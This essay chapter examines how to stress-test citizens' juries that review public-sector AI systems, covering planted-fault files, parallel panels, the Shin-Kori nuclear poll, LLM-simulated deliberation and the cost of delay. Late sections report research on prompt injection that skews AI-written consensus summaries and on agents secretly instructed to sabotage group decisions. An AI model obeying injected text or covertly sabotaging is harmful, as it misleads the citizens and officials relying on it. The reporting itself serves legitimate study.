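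A review panel's procedure is easier to check than its decisions. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, for instance, develops a framework called C-JuRI for judging the rigour of citizens' juries. But a jury can miss a crucial number even when the organisers follow the procedure correctly, so testers also have to examine what panels decide.

### What counts as failure

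The most obvious way a review can fail is by missing a serious fault, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did with Robodebt in 2017. A review can also reject a sound system, a mistake that is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits the system would have brought. The verdict may depend on who framed the question, as it could have in Brussels, where the organisers discouraged jurors from asking whether to use AI at all. Someone with a stake in the result may also capture the review, for instance by choosing friendly witnesses or withholding documents.

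Two panels can disagree even when the review process works well. For example, two juries may choose different thresholds for a fraud tool because their members differ in how much they care about inconvenience to honest people. Their disagreement is a problem if it arises only because one jury heard from the supplier last.

Testers have to measure missed faults and wrong rejections together, because a panel that rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose one in ten proposed systems is seriously faulty, and a review stops 75 per cent of those but also 25 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 proposals, it would stop seven or eight faulty systems and 22 or 23 sound ones, so about three-quarters of its rejections would be mistaken. That error rate might be tolerable if agencies could answer the objections and reapply within a month, but not if a rejection ended the project.

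| Test | Failure it could reveal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give panels the file of a past system with known faults | Missed faults, or wrong rejections if some files describe sound systems | Partly: lay people have judged a shelved system, but without an agreed right answer |
| Plant a fault in a file | Missed faults | Yes, on reviewers for medical journals; apparently only a proposal for citizens' panels |
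| Put one case before parallel panels | Verdicts that depend on who is in the room | Yes, with a handful of panels |
| Vary the witnesses, the order or the wording | Framing and capture | Organisers have varied the order of printed arguments; varying the witnesses is a proposal |
| Shorten the time | Faults missed under pressure | Short sessions have taken place; matching them with longer ones on the same AI system is a proposal |
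| Put saboteurs among the participants | Capture | Only with AI agents |

### Files with known or planted faults

Robodebt would make a good test file. Testers would give a panel only papers that existed before the launch, and change the names so that members did not recognise the scheme. One version of the file could include the lawyers' warning about averaging, and another could not mention averaging at all, as in the Cabinet proposal. A panel with the second version could find the fault only by asking how the software calculated a debt. Comparing the results from the two versions would show how far the review depends on the agency being honest.

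Panels would also need files on systems that worked. One candidate is the child protection tool in Colorado, which a randomised trial linked to fewer injuries, although people could still reasonably object to it on other grounds. The Austrian study of an employment algorithm came closest to such a test, but the agency had shelved the algorithm without using it, so there were no results to compare with the participants' verdicts.

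People who compile a file on an old scandal know which page mattered, and may make it too easy to find. Testers have more control if they plant a fault themselves. They could write two files based on the earlier example of benefit claims in two districts. In the faulty file, uneven checks would make claimants in the north look less honest than those in the south. In the sound file, officers would have checked the same number of claims in each district. Both files would give the number of checks in an appendix.

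Testers must decide in advance what counts as catching the fault. A panel should get credit if it asks how many claims the officers checked or makes its approval depend on better training data, but not if it rejects the faulty system because it dislikes fraud detection. Scorers should not know which file each panel received. Van der Veer and colleagues took a related precaution in the 2019 juries on accuracy and explanation, where the people who designed and ran the juries did not collect or analyse the qualitative data.

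Medical journals have tested their expert reviewers by planting errors in papers, with discouraging results. The article *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. The papers reported randomised trials that a journal had already published. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another test, in which 68 per cent of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

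A jury may do better than a lone reviewer because it can question the agency. But the jury will depend on a technical witness to find faults in the data, and these experiments suggest that the witness needs testing too. Planted faults could also help train witnesses. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, junior doctors learned to review papers by working on manuscripts that each contained ten deliberate errors.

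Organisers should tell jurors beforehand that the case is a test and that the file may contain planted faults. Otherwise, jurors would spend days on a decision they wrongly believed was real. The warning will probably make them more alert than a normal jury, so the test may overstate how many faults the review would catch in practice.

### If nine panels out of twelve catch the fault

If 12 panels reviewed the faulty file and nine caught the fault, the observed rate would be 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 43 to 95 per cent.

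These limits come from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated independent trials with the same chance of success. If panels caught this fault only 43 per cent of the time, nine or more out of 12 would catch it in about one test in forty. If they caught it 95 per cent of the time, nine or fewer would catch it about as rarely. Any true rate between those limits is reasonably compatible with the observed result, so the agency cannot tell whether its review misses one such fault in twenty or more than half of them.

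A test with 12 panels can still expose a very bad process. If only two caught the fault, the interval for the detection rate would run from about 2 to 48 per cent, so the review would very probably be missing more than half of such faults. The test is too small to certify a good process, however, because the interval would reach down to 74 per cent even if all 12 panels caught the fault.

Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either side of 75 per cent would take about 72 panels. If each juror were paid £525, as in the 2019 juries, 12 panels of 18 people would cost about £113,000 and 72 would cost about £680,000, before venues, facilitators and witnesses. Testers would also need more panels for the sound version of the file. Testing whether a change in the process helps would take about 58 panels with the change and 58 without it, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement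 from 50 to 75 per cent.

Recruiting jurors adds to the work. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, a study that used citizens' juries, cites an older manual that recommended cold calling and warned that finding each juror would take 180 calls. At that rate, filling 12 juries of 18 would take nearly 39,000 calls. The study's organisers recruited online instead.

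A single welfare agency could not justify this for one fraud model. A national body could, if it tested faults that occur in many systems and shared the results with every agency. It could also plant several faults in each file, as the BMJ experiment did, to learn more from each panel. But the extra information would be less useful than it seems, because a panel that finds one fault will start to look for others.

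### The same case before different panels

Parallel panels are useful even when nobody knows the right answer, but there need to be many of them. When the Manchester and Coventry juries differed over recruitment software, two panels were too few to show whether the difference came from the cities, the jurors or a persuasive remark on the third day.

A larger exercise took place in Canada in 2016. *Addressing the affordability of cancer drugs* describes five two-day citizen panels in four provinces, with separate English and French panels in Quebec. A sixth panel later brought together people from the earlier ones and from a similar event in British Columbia. This design is good for hearing from different regions and then looking for common ground, but it is less good for measuring how much panels' conclusions vary by chance, because a difference between Ontario and Nova Scotia might reflect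 a real difference in opinion. To measure chance variation, organisers would have to draw several panels from the same population and give them all the same evidence.

Organizers could change one thing at a time. To find out whether jurors merely repeat their witnesses, they could have half the panels hear one pair of experts and half hear another, with the same facts in the file. In the juries on patient records, jurors questioned the experts critically, and some changed their minds after talking to one another. In a tougher test, one witness would omit a known weakness, and the organizers would check whether jurors or the other witness brought it up.

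### The Shin-Kori poll

South Korea's 2017 poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, is worth examining even though it was not about AI. The organizers put a technical question to a large panel and kept detailed records, and the poll drew specific complaints about order, framing and time.

South Korea's President Moon Jae-in had suspended construction of two nuclear reactors and promised to consult the public. His government chose a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The organising committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, records that 5,981 of them were willing to take part. The committee invited 500, and 471 completed the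 process. They received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 online lectures, then met for a three-day forum.

The committee worked for about three months, from 24 July to 20 October. Participants were involved for 33 days, including the forum. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the reactors' operator expected a three-month halt in construction to cost it about 100 billion won ($88 million). In the final survey, 59.5 per cent supported resuming construction, and the government resumed it.

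The design included some checks. James Fishkin, who created deliberative polling, wrote in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that the 500 should differ little from the 20,000 in their attitudes and demographics. For fairness, the committee also reversed the order of the two sides' chapters in a random half of the sourcebooks. Organisers could use the same method to easily test whether order affects votes. Experts checked the sourcebook's numbers, but nobody reviewed the arguments without figures, so a misleading one could have got through.

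Critics thought the framing had influenced the result, but they disagreed about the direction. *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an article in The Dissolve by an opponent of the reactors, argues that people voted to finish them because so much money had already gone into them. Participedia reports the opposite complaint, that stopping work before the poll put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors. Both effects may have been real. Parallel panels could have measured them if some had considered reactors that nobody had started to build. The choice of question also mattered, since 53.2 per cent of the same participants wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run.

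Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, conclude that the order of speakers was a problem because participants gave too much weight to what they had heard last. When the final survey asked what the government should do next, participants mentioned local people, companies and land more often than any topic except nuclear power and renewables. The study materials had hardly mentioned compensation for residents, but just before the survey, a speaker for the side that wanted to halt construction had described people near another nuclear plant who were asking to move away.

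That is plausible but not proven, because every participant heard the same closing speeches. The survey question about what should follow a cancellation might also have led people to think of compensation. In any case, the speaker's side lost the vote. Splitting the forum between two halls and reversing the closing speeches in one would have been a much better test.

The poll's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points. This measures how much the result might have changed with a different random sample of people. It doesn't cover the effect of a different final speaker, sourcebook or question, because the poll effectively tried only one of each.

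Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with a 2012 poll in Japan, during which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The two polls asked different questions in different countries, so they are not parallel panels, but they suggest that the method does not always push people towards the same side.

Many participants also complained of too little time for discussion. Groups of nine or ten had 60 minutes per session, or about six minutes per person, and spent some of that agreeing on a question for each side. Other organisers have allowed less time. *The Effectiveness of Adaptations for Online Remote Public Deliberation Across Three Continents* describes two-hour video sessions with young people in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about a mental health databank. The researchers assessed whether people took part equally, respected one another, considered society as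 a whole and gave reasons. A shortened review of an AI system would also need to test whether the panel still catches the planted fault.

### Can AI agents stand in for a panel?

Simulated panels would be much cheaper than real ones, and a language model can write a discussion between invented citizens in minutes. Some scholars of deliberation argued for such simulations before anyone had tested the idea thoroughly. New facilitators could practise by joining a simulated discussion as it unfolds, and a council that could not afford an assembly might get some of the benefits. The scholars wanted simulations to support human deliberation, not replace it. They warned that models might misrepresent marginalised groups, and called for comparisons with real deliberations.

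In September 2026, Jang, Min and colleagues made such a comparison in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using the Shin-Kori poll. For each of six language models, they created 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real respondent to the committee's first survey. The agents stated their opinion, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

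Jang and colleagues also ran two variations. In one, which they call a sealed monologue, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. In the other, the agents debated after being reminded of their real respondents' answers to the first survey. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction among those who chose a side. On this measure, the real panel's final figure was 59.2 per cent, slightly below the official result.

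| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
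| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction. After the debate, all six simulations had a majority for halting it, with support for resuming 10 to 29 points below the real figure. Their initial levels of support were also wrong, ranging from 29 to 89 per cent. Reading the arguments slightly raised support among the real participants but lowered it in five of the six simulations.

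The real panel's percentages looked steady, but the share of its members who were undecided fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel, and support for halting also grew.

Averaged across the models, 28 per cent of agents ended the debate with a different answer from the one they had given after reading. In the monologue condition, where agents talked to nobody, 24 per cent changed their answer. The final percentages in the two conditions were never more than nine points apart, so most of what looked like persuasion could have happened without any discussion.

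A further test by Jang and colleagues suggests why. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving its source. When the argument was labelled as one the agent itself had just made, between 81 and 93 per cent of agents switched sides. Far fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's, and in every model fewer switched with that label than with no label. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent switched when the argument was labelled as the agent's own, 75 per cent when it had no label and 18 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's.

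Reminding the agents of the respondent's first answer brought five of the six models just above 50 per cent for resuming, mostly because the agents took whichever side the reminder gave. Lack of information about the outcome did not explain the gap from the real result, since all six models could correctly identify the real panel's recommendation. Giving the reactors a fictional name brought none of the models more than two points closer to the real result.

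The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. The agents had only five facts about each person, and Jang and colleagues ran the models with their reasoning mode off. The study also covered only one poll. More elaborate agents might do better. The simple ones usually identified which of two groups was more supportive of resuming construction, but their estimates of how many people in each group agreed were off by between 10 and 32 points on average.

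If simulated panels in a stress test caught a planted fault 75 per cent of the time, the agency would learn how often the model behind them catches that fault, but not how often citizens would. Running a thousand simulated panels would give a very narrow interval around the model's rate, but the rate for citizens might still be different.

Transcripts can mislead as well. In separate simulated debates on environmental and family policy, Jang and colleagues had other models score the quality of the discussion. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on justification, respect and responding to others as groups in which some did. A polite and well-reasoned transcript of a human panel may also not show whether the participants were listening to each other.

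They can learn more by using a similar control with people. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* describes an American trial about deciding on another person's behalf whether they should take part in research. It randomly assigned 503 people aged 50 or over to a day of education and discussion, to reading the experts' slides at home, or to answering surveys only. Comparing the groups can separate the effect of the event from the effects of reading the slides and of answering the same questions twice. The design's weakness is that a quarter of the people assigned to the discussion did not attend.

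### Simulated meetings and simulated saboteurs

Other researchers have used agents to study the process rather than to predict the public's verdict. In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) asked how much a bus network would depend on who came to the planning meetings. They kept the map, the demand for travel and the planning method fixed, and chose eight agents for each meeting from a pool of 64 invented residents. Some meetings were representative, while others had too many people from one group, such as affluent older car owners or people who relied on buses. The resident agents criticised and voted on a plan, and a planning agent revised it over up to eight rounds.

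Who attended the meetings made no statistically significant difference to the average results on either of two standard test networks. On the smaller network, representative meetings tended to produce plans with fewer very bad journeys. In the version without discussion, the software picked from a list of existing plans according to the group's preferences. Attendance made no difference there because the software happened to pick the same plan for every group.

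The small effect of attendance may be due more to the agents than to how public meetings work. AGORA ran on GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models that Jang and colleagues tested. They found that two of the model's simulated citizens with the same sex, age, education and region gave identical pairs of answers to survey questions 51 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people matched in the same way. If AGORA's agents are this alike, changing which of them attend may make little difference. Cho and Wu describe AGORA as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a replica of real meetings.

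Their result on approval rules is more useful. They added a minimum average vote, a limit on unserved demand, and limits on the gaps between groups. On the smaller network, at least 90 per cent of runs with each type of meeting met all the conditions. On the larger one, at least half failed to. An agency that sets error limits for its AI systems could likewise test them on several past systems first, because limits that suit one system might block nearly all the others.

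Equilibria Network, a research group, tried to simulate capture. Ten agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds. Some had secret instructions to waste the resources while appearing reasonable. The group tested direct voting, elected representatives, and a system in which agents could delegate their votes, and varied the share of saboteurs from none to 90 per cent. Collective decisions broke down only when the share was very high.

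This offers little reassurance, because the saboteurs kept drifting back towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the voting systems never faced a determined attack. The group presented the experiment as a demonstration of how such tests could work. Human testers could also drift towards cooperation, and a panel that resists their half-hearted lobbying might not resist a supplier with a large contract at stake.

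Using AI to summarise what participants say also creates a new opportunity for capture. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants could manipulate AI-written statements of a group's shared view through the text they submitted. Additional training made the model more resistant, but it remained vulnerable, especially when the group had no clear view to begin with. The tests used small models, and stronger ones may resist better. A stress test should therefore include manipulative contributions, and in a real review, people should compare the summary with what participants wrote.

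### What agents are still good for

Agents can help organisers rehearse. A facilitator can practise with a simulated group that keeps interrupting, and staff can test their software and timetable before 20 jurors arrive. These uses do not require the agents to reproduce the public's opinions.

People are a better choice for testing the briefing material. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people online the same facts about a street redesign, either as text and pictures or as a narrated 360-degree video. Those who saw the video remembered more and later said different things to AI assistants about the project, such as more often mentioning who would benefit. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that cities use similar experiments to test their own materials before a consultation. Such an experiment would cost far less than running dozens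 of juries, although it tests how individuals respond to information, not how a group reaches a verdict.

The most promising use of agents is to suggest arguments that organisers might have overlooked. In the policy debates that Jang and colleagues ran with GPT-6-sol, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and about three-quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. A list of reasons can be useful even if the agents are wrong about how many people accept each one. But Jang and colleagues had no data on the range of arguments that real people make, so they could not check what the agents left out.

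An ordinary jury could provide that check. Before it met, organisers would have agents list arguments for and against the fraud tool, then seal the list. Afterwards, they would compare it with what the jurors and affected people had said. If the list lacked the point that disabled people often move house to be near their carers, the organisers would know not to rely on agents to speak for claimants. If it contained a good argument that nobody in the room had raised, they could add it to the briefing for the next jury.

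## Is deliberation too slow for automated decisions?

Even a panel that reliably caught faults would be of little use if its verdict always came too late. The objection that deliberation is too slow contains four claims. First, AI decision systems handle thousands of cases a day, far more than any panel could examine. Second, suppliers replace their models every few months, so a panel may spend weeks judging a model that is no longer in use. Third, emergencies allow no delay. Fourth, while a panel meets, people go without a service that might have helped them.

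Delaying a useful tool can do serious harm. If officials in Colorado had known that their child protection tool would reduce injuries, a four-month review would have meant four months of avoidable harm to children. They did not know this, so researchers ran a trial.

### Governments in a hurry

The American military has made a blunt case for speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, told its leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). By alignment he presumably meant how closely an AI system does what people want. He ordered officials to arrange for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. His list of possible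 barriers includes testing and certification, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers".

Civilian governments mostly want AI to clear backlogs. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, expects it to save thousands of days of staff time at the Ministry of Justice and cut court delays, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). i24NEWS's *The end of bureaucratic delays?* (2026) describes an AI project at Israel's welfare ministry that should relieve social workers of administrative work. In the United States, PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) covers states that use AI on unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's welfare department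 is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and says staff will make all the decisions.

None of these officials was arguing against citizens' juries, but some people who favour citizen deliberation also worry about time. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay about the risks of the most powerful AI, says a worldwide series of in-person assemblies would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but concedes that "we may not have that much time".

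### Thousands of cases a day

Reviewers approve a rule, and the software then applies it to every case, so the review takes the same time however many cases there are each day. Suppose a system decides 2,000 cases each working day, or about 500,000 a year. A jury of 20 that met for 30 hours would spend 600 person-hours on the review, or a little over four seconds for each of the first year's cases. For a system that decided 500 cases a year, the same jury would spend more than one person-hour on each.

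High volume is a reason to hold a review, because a carelessly designed rule harms everyone it applies to until somebody stops it, not just the people on one caseworker's list. Income averaging, which Australia's Robodebt scheme later automated, had done limited damage while compliance officers still reviewed the files themselves.

This answer works best for software with a fixed rule or a fixed score. A language model that reads applications has no single rule that reviewers can inspect, and it may treat two people with the same facts differently. Reviewers could still judge its behaviour on a set of past cases, running each case several times to see how often the answer changes. They would miss rare faults, though. If a model makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At 2,000 cases a day, the mistake would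 affect someone about once a week. Reviewers who approve such a system need to rely more on appeals and monitoring after it goes into use.

### Models that change every few months

If an agency followed Hegseth's 30-day standard, it could change models several times during a four-month review, so a panel that tried to approve each version would never catch up.

But much of what a panel decides does not depend on which version of the system is in use. For example, a panel can decide how many honest people an agency may investigate to catch one more fraud, or require that no payment stops until an official has found something wrong. These are judgements about how to treat people, and a supplier's update should not change them. Technical staff can check a new version against these standards in days, and the panel needs to meet again only if one of the agreed triggers for reopening an approval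 applies.

A British jury on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it, produced standards of this type. The ICO commissioned the jury to inform guidance for developers. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* reports that jurors strongly supported restrictions on using brain data for advertising or for automated decisions about access to services such as insurance. They also opposed using it to monitor employees' focus. Restrictions like these can apply to devices that haven't been designed yet.

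An agency can also decline to upgrade. Hegseth's argument for constant updates is about a race against military adversaries, which a housing office does not face. Fraudsters adapt and suppliers withdraw old models, so a civilian agency cannot keep the same software forever. But it can usually choose the month it switches and write a notice period into the contract.

Even AI developers can partly choose their pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay co-written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress at the frontier. It proposes that a global citizens' assembly set the pace. No agency can wait for such an assembly, and the proposal is much more ambitious than reviewing a benefits system.

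It is harder to avoid reopening a review when an update lets the software do new things. For example, an assistant that only drafted letters for an official to sign might now be able to send them and close the file. Accuracy tests on past cases would not reveal this change, because the letters could be as good as before. The approval should therefore list what the software may do on its own, and the panel should review any addition to that list.

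### How long recent reviews took

Meetings for several recent deliberative exercises on AI and related technology took far less time than the year or more that people often expect of citizens' assemblies.

| Exercise | Who took part | Meetings | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO jury on neurotechnology, March 2026 | 20 people | Three online sessions in two weeks | Expectations for regulators and developers |
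| Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 people | Four days over two weekends | 20 proposals |
| Public review of Consult, a British government tool, May and June 2025 | 144 people | 18 workshops in two weeks | A rating of one named tool, with advice |

The complete processes took longer. Nesta, the research foundation that ran the neurotechnology jury, received the commission in February 2026 and held the sessions in March. The report came out on 22 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026). The whole process took about five months, including about four after the sessions ended.

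The Swiss assembly followed a similar pattern. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and gave people several weeks to answer a questionnaire. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers drew 40 participants by weighted lottery. On the last day, 16 November, the participants watched staff edit the proposals on a large screen and approved the final wording. The report containing the proposals is dated February 2026.

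An agency short of time could copy the Swiss method of drafting and have the panel's verdict the same evening. The full report, with its account of who said what, could follow later. This would save more time than cutting the sessions, which are already short. Even with three sessions, the neurotechnology jury did not have time to discuss what sort of future people wanted with these devices.

Neither of these groups was judging a particular system. The review of Consult comes closer. Consult uses AI to find themes in the public's replies to government consultations, and Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* sets out how the foundation had people assess it:

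1. An independent expert checks the tool against a standard list of risks, using documents such as pilot evaluations.
2. Staff turn the findings into short videos, which others check for accuracy and balance.
3. Small groups watch the videos, discuss the tool's benefits and dangers, and answer polls before and after.
4. Nesta publishes a summary label and a report, including the developers' response and any changes they plan.

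Two of the five parts of each workshop contain videos about the specific tool. The general videos, such as those explaining what AI is, stay the same for every tool, so a second review takes less preparation than the first. Nesta has since used the process on Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *Public AI assurance* reports 36 workshops and 281 participants across both tools. After discussing Magic Notes, 74 per cent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025).

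These workshops are quick partly because they require less of participants. Each one on Magic Notes lasted about three and a half hours, compared with five days for the 2019 juries on accuracy and explanation. Participants learn about the tool from videos based on the expert's assessment, so they are unlikely to find a fault that the expert misses or the agency hides. The developers must respond to the findings but can go ahead regardless. The process seems well suited to tools with modest risks but too limited for one that could stop a family's income.

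### Emergencies

An emergency is the wrong time to convene a citizens' assembly. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs an assembly might be given before, during or after a crisis. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They are badly suited to working out what has gone wrong with a technical system, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. Officials should choose the emergency response, but an assembly can help set limits on it beforehand and judge afterward whether officials kept to them.

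This blog essay does not test the idea, but the division makes sense. For example, a council might want software to hand out emergency grants after a flood. In an ordinary year, a citizens' panel could agree that the software may approve grants at once but a person must confirm every refusal. That rule lets most of the money go out the same day. It accepts some wrong payments, which the council can try to recover, to avoid wrong refusals, which might leave someone without a bed. The panel could also forbid the council from reusing the applications for fraud checks, and require it to switch the software off after 30 days unless councillors vote to continue.

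The Brussels jury on electricity shortages also set a limit in advance when it said that a system should never cut anyone off without checking their situation. Grid operators have no time to check thousands of homes once the supply starts to fail. To follow the rule, they would need to keep an up-to-date register of households that depend on medical equipment. Limits set in advance can therefore require preparation, and if nobody pays for it, officials will break the rule in the first shortage.

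Limits agreed beforehand will not fit every crisis, since they will miss the next one if they are too specific and hardly constrain anyone if they are too general. Judging officials afterwards does nothing for people harmed in the meantime, as the long aftermath of Robodebt showed. A deadline for the later review would help, as would an order to keep records from the first day, because without records the reviewers would have little to examine.

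Who gets to declare an emergency also matters. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" in a race that he expects to last for the foreseeable future, so emergency powers on those terms would have no foreseeable end. His board can waive internal rules but not statutes, which suggests that a legislature should put reviews in law if it wants to prevent a minister in a hurry from waiving them.

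Governments sometimes create their own urgency. In New Zealand, a benefit law change that the government rushed through in 2025 led to wrongly suspended payments, according to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). The association is a union that opposes job cuts at the ministry, so it has an interest in blaming the cuts. It describes staff overwhelmed by paperwork and does not say that software caused the errors. It fears that more automated decisions with less human oversight would repeat such mistakes on a larger scale.

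### Which systems can skip the queue

Most software that governments buy does not need review by a panel. American states use AI for work ranging from permits to prescriptions, and the stakes vary widely. A clerk can move a misfiled permit application the next morning, but if software approves the wrong drug, the patient may take it before anyone can correct the error.

To decide how much review a system needs, a government could consider how badly its worst likely error would hurt someone, whether the agency could correct that error, and how many people it would affect. Some uses, such as stopping benefits, detaining people or investigating parents, would always need a full review. Others, like routing post, would need none. Systems in between could go through workshops like Nesta's.

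The middle group is hard to classify. A Magic Notes summary that left out a child's remark could influence what a social worker does months later, even though the tool looks clerical. Small harms also add up. If an unnecessary request for a payslip takes a claimant one hour, 100,000 such requests take 100,000 hours, even though no single request seems worth a complaint.

Agencies will be tempted to put their systems in the lowest group. An outside body could check a random sample, but a small sample would often miss systems that were wrongly classified. Suppose an agency has 30 systems that skipped review, and three of them should not have. An auditor who examined three at random would have only a 28 per cent chance of picking at least one of those three. Publishing the whole list, with a sentence on what each system does to people, would be cheaper and would let claimants' groups and journalists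 object. Legislators could also name the uses that always need review, so that the agency has less to decide.

### Panels that already exist

Organisers lose time at the start finding a venue, facilitators and jurors for each new question. A permanent body would avoid most of this delay. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report from a one-day event in spring 2026, which recommends that the British government set up a standing, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public, so the recommendation is not evidence of what a random sample of citizens would want.

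A standing assembly would save only weeks, since the neurotechnology jury met within two months of its commission even though Nesta had to recruit every member. Experience might save more time, because members who had already reviewed one fraud model would not need another introduction to false positives.

Experience also has drawbacks. Members who see the same officials every month may come to think like them, and suppliers would know whom to lobby. Long service would also narrow the range of people who can take part. In Switzerland, 49 per cent of those willing to give up four days had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and a smaller share were on the political right. The organisers corrected for education when they drew the final 40. A two-year commitment would probably make the imbalance worse, and organisers would have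 fewer volunteers to choose from when correcting it.

One compromise would be to give perhaps 200 people the basic training and keep them in a pool for a year. An organiser would draw 20 of them by lot a few days before each review, so lobbyists would not know whom to approach, and nobody would serve often. This design is inferred from the problems above and would need to be tested.

A standing panel also needs a time limit, or an agency could fairly complain that it might wait forever. If the system goes ahead automatically when the panel runs out of time, the agency has a reason to hand over its documents late, while automatic refusal gives members who dislike the system a reason to stall. The time limit should start only once the panel's technical adviser confirms that the file is complete, and an elected body should decide whether the system goes ahead if the panel has not finished in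 time.

### What a delay costs

Whether people lose more from waiting than they gain from a review depends on quantities that can be written down. On money alone, a review is worth holding when

*p* × *H* > *B* × *t* + *q* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the review catches a serious fault that would otherwise have gone into use, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. *B* is the system's monthly benefit, and *t* is the number of months the review delays it. *q* is the chance that the panel rejects a sound system, and *G* is the total value of that system.

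In an invented example, *H* is £10 million, *B* is £200,000, *t* is four months, *q* is 5 per cent and *G* is £5 million. The delay costs £800,000, and the risk of a wrong rejection costs another £250,000. The total of £1.05 million is 10.5 per cent of *H*, so the review pays for itself if *p* is higher than 10.5 per cent.

*p* is the probability that a proposed system is seriously faulty multiplied by the probability that the panel notices the fault. If one system in five is faulty, the panel has to catch just over half of the faults to justify the wait. If only one in ten is faulty, even a panel that catches every fault would not quite justify it.

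The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Cost of delay | Cost of wrong rejections | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £800,000 | £250,000 | 10.5% |
| The review adds only one month | £200,000 | £250,000 | 4.5% |
| A backlog stretches the delay to a year | £2.4 million | £250,000 | 26.5% |
| The chance of a wrong rejection is 20% | £800,000 | £1 million | 18% |
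| The harm at stake is only £1 million | £800,000 | £250,000 | 105%, so the review cannot pay |

The last row shows why low-stakes systems might be allowed to skip review. The 20 per cent row describes a panel that rejects a quarter of sound systems when four in five are sound. Wrong rejections then cost more than the delay, although critics of deliberation usually complain about the delay. Letting agencies revise and resubmit rejected proposals would reduce this cost. If a wrongly rejected system won approval two months later, each mistake would cost £400,000 instead of £5 million, and with the original 5 per cent chance of a wrong rejection, *p* would have to exceed only 8.2 per cent.

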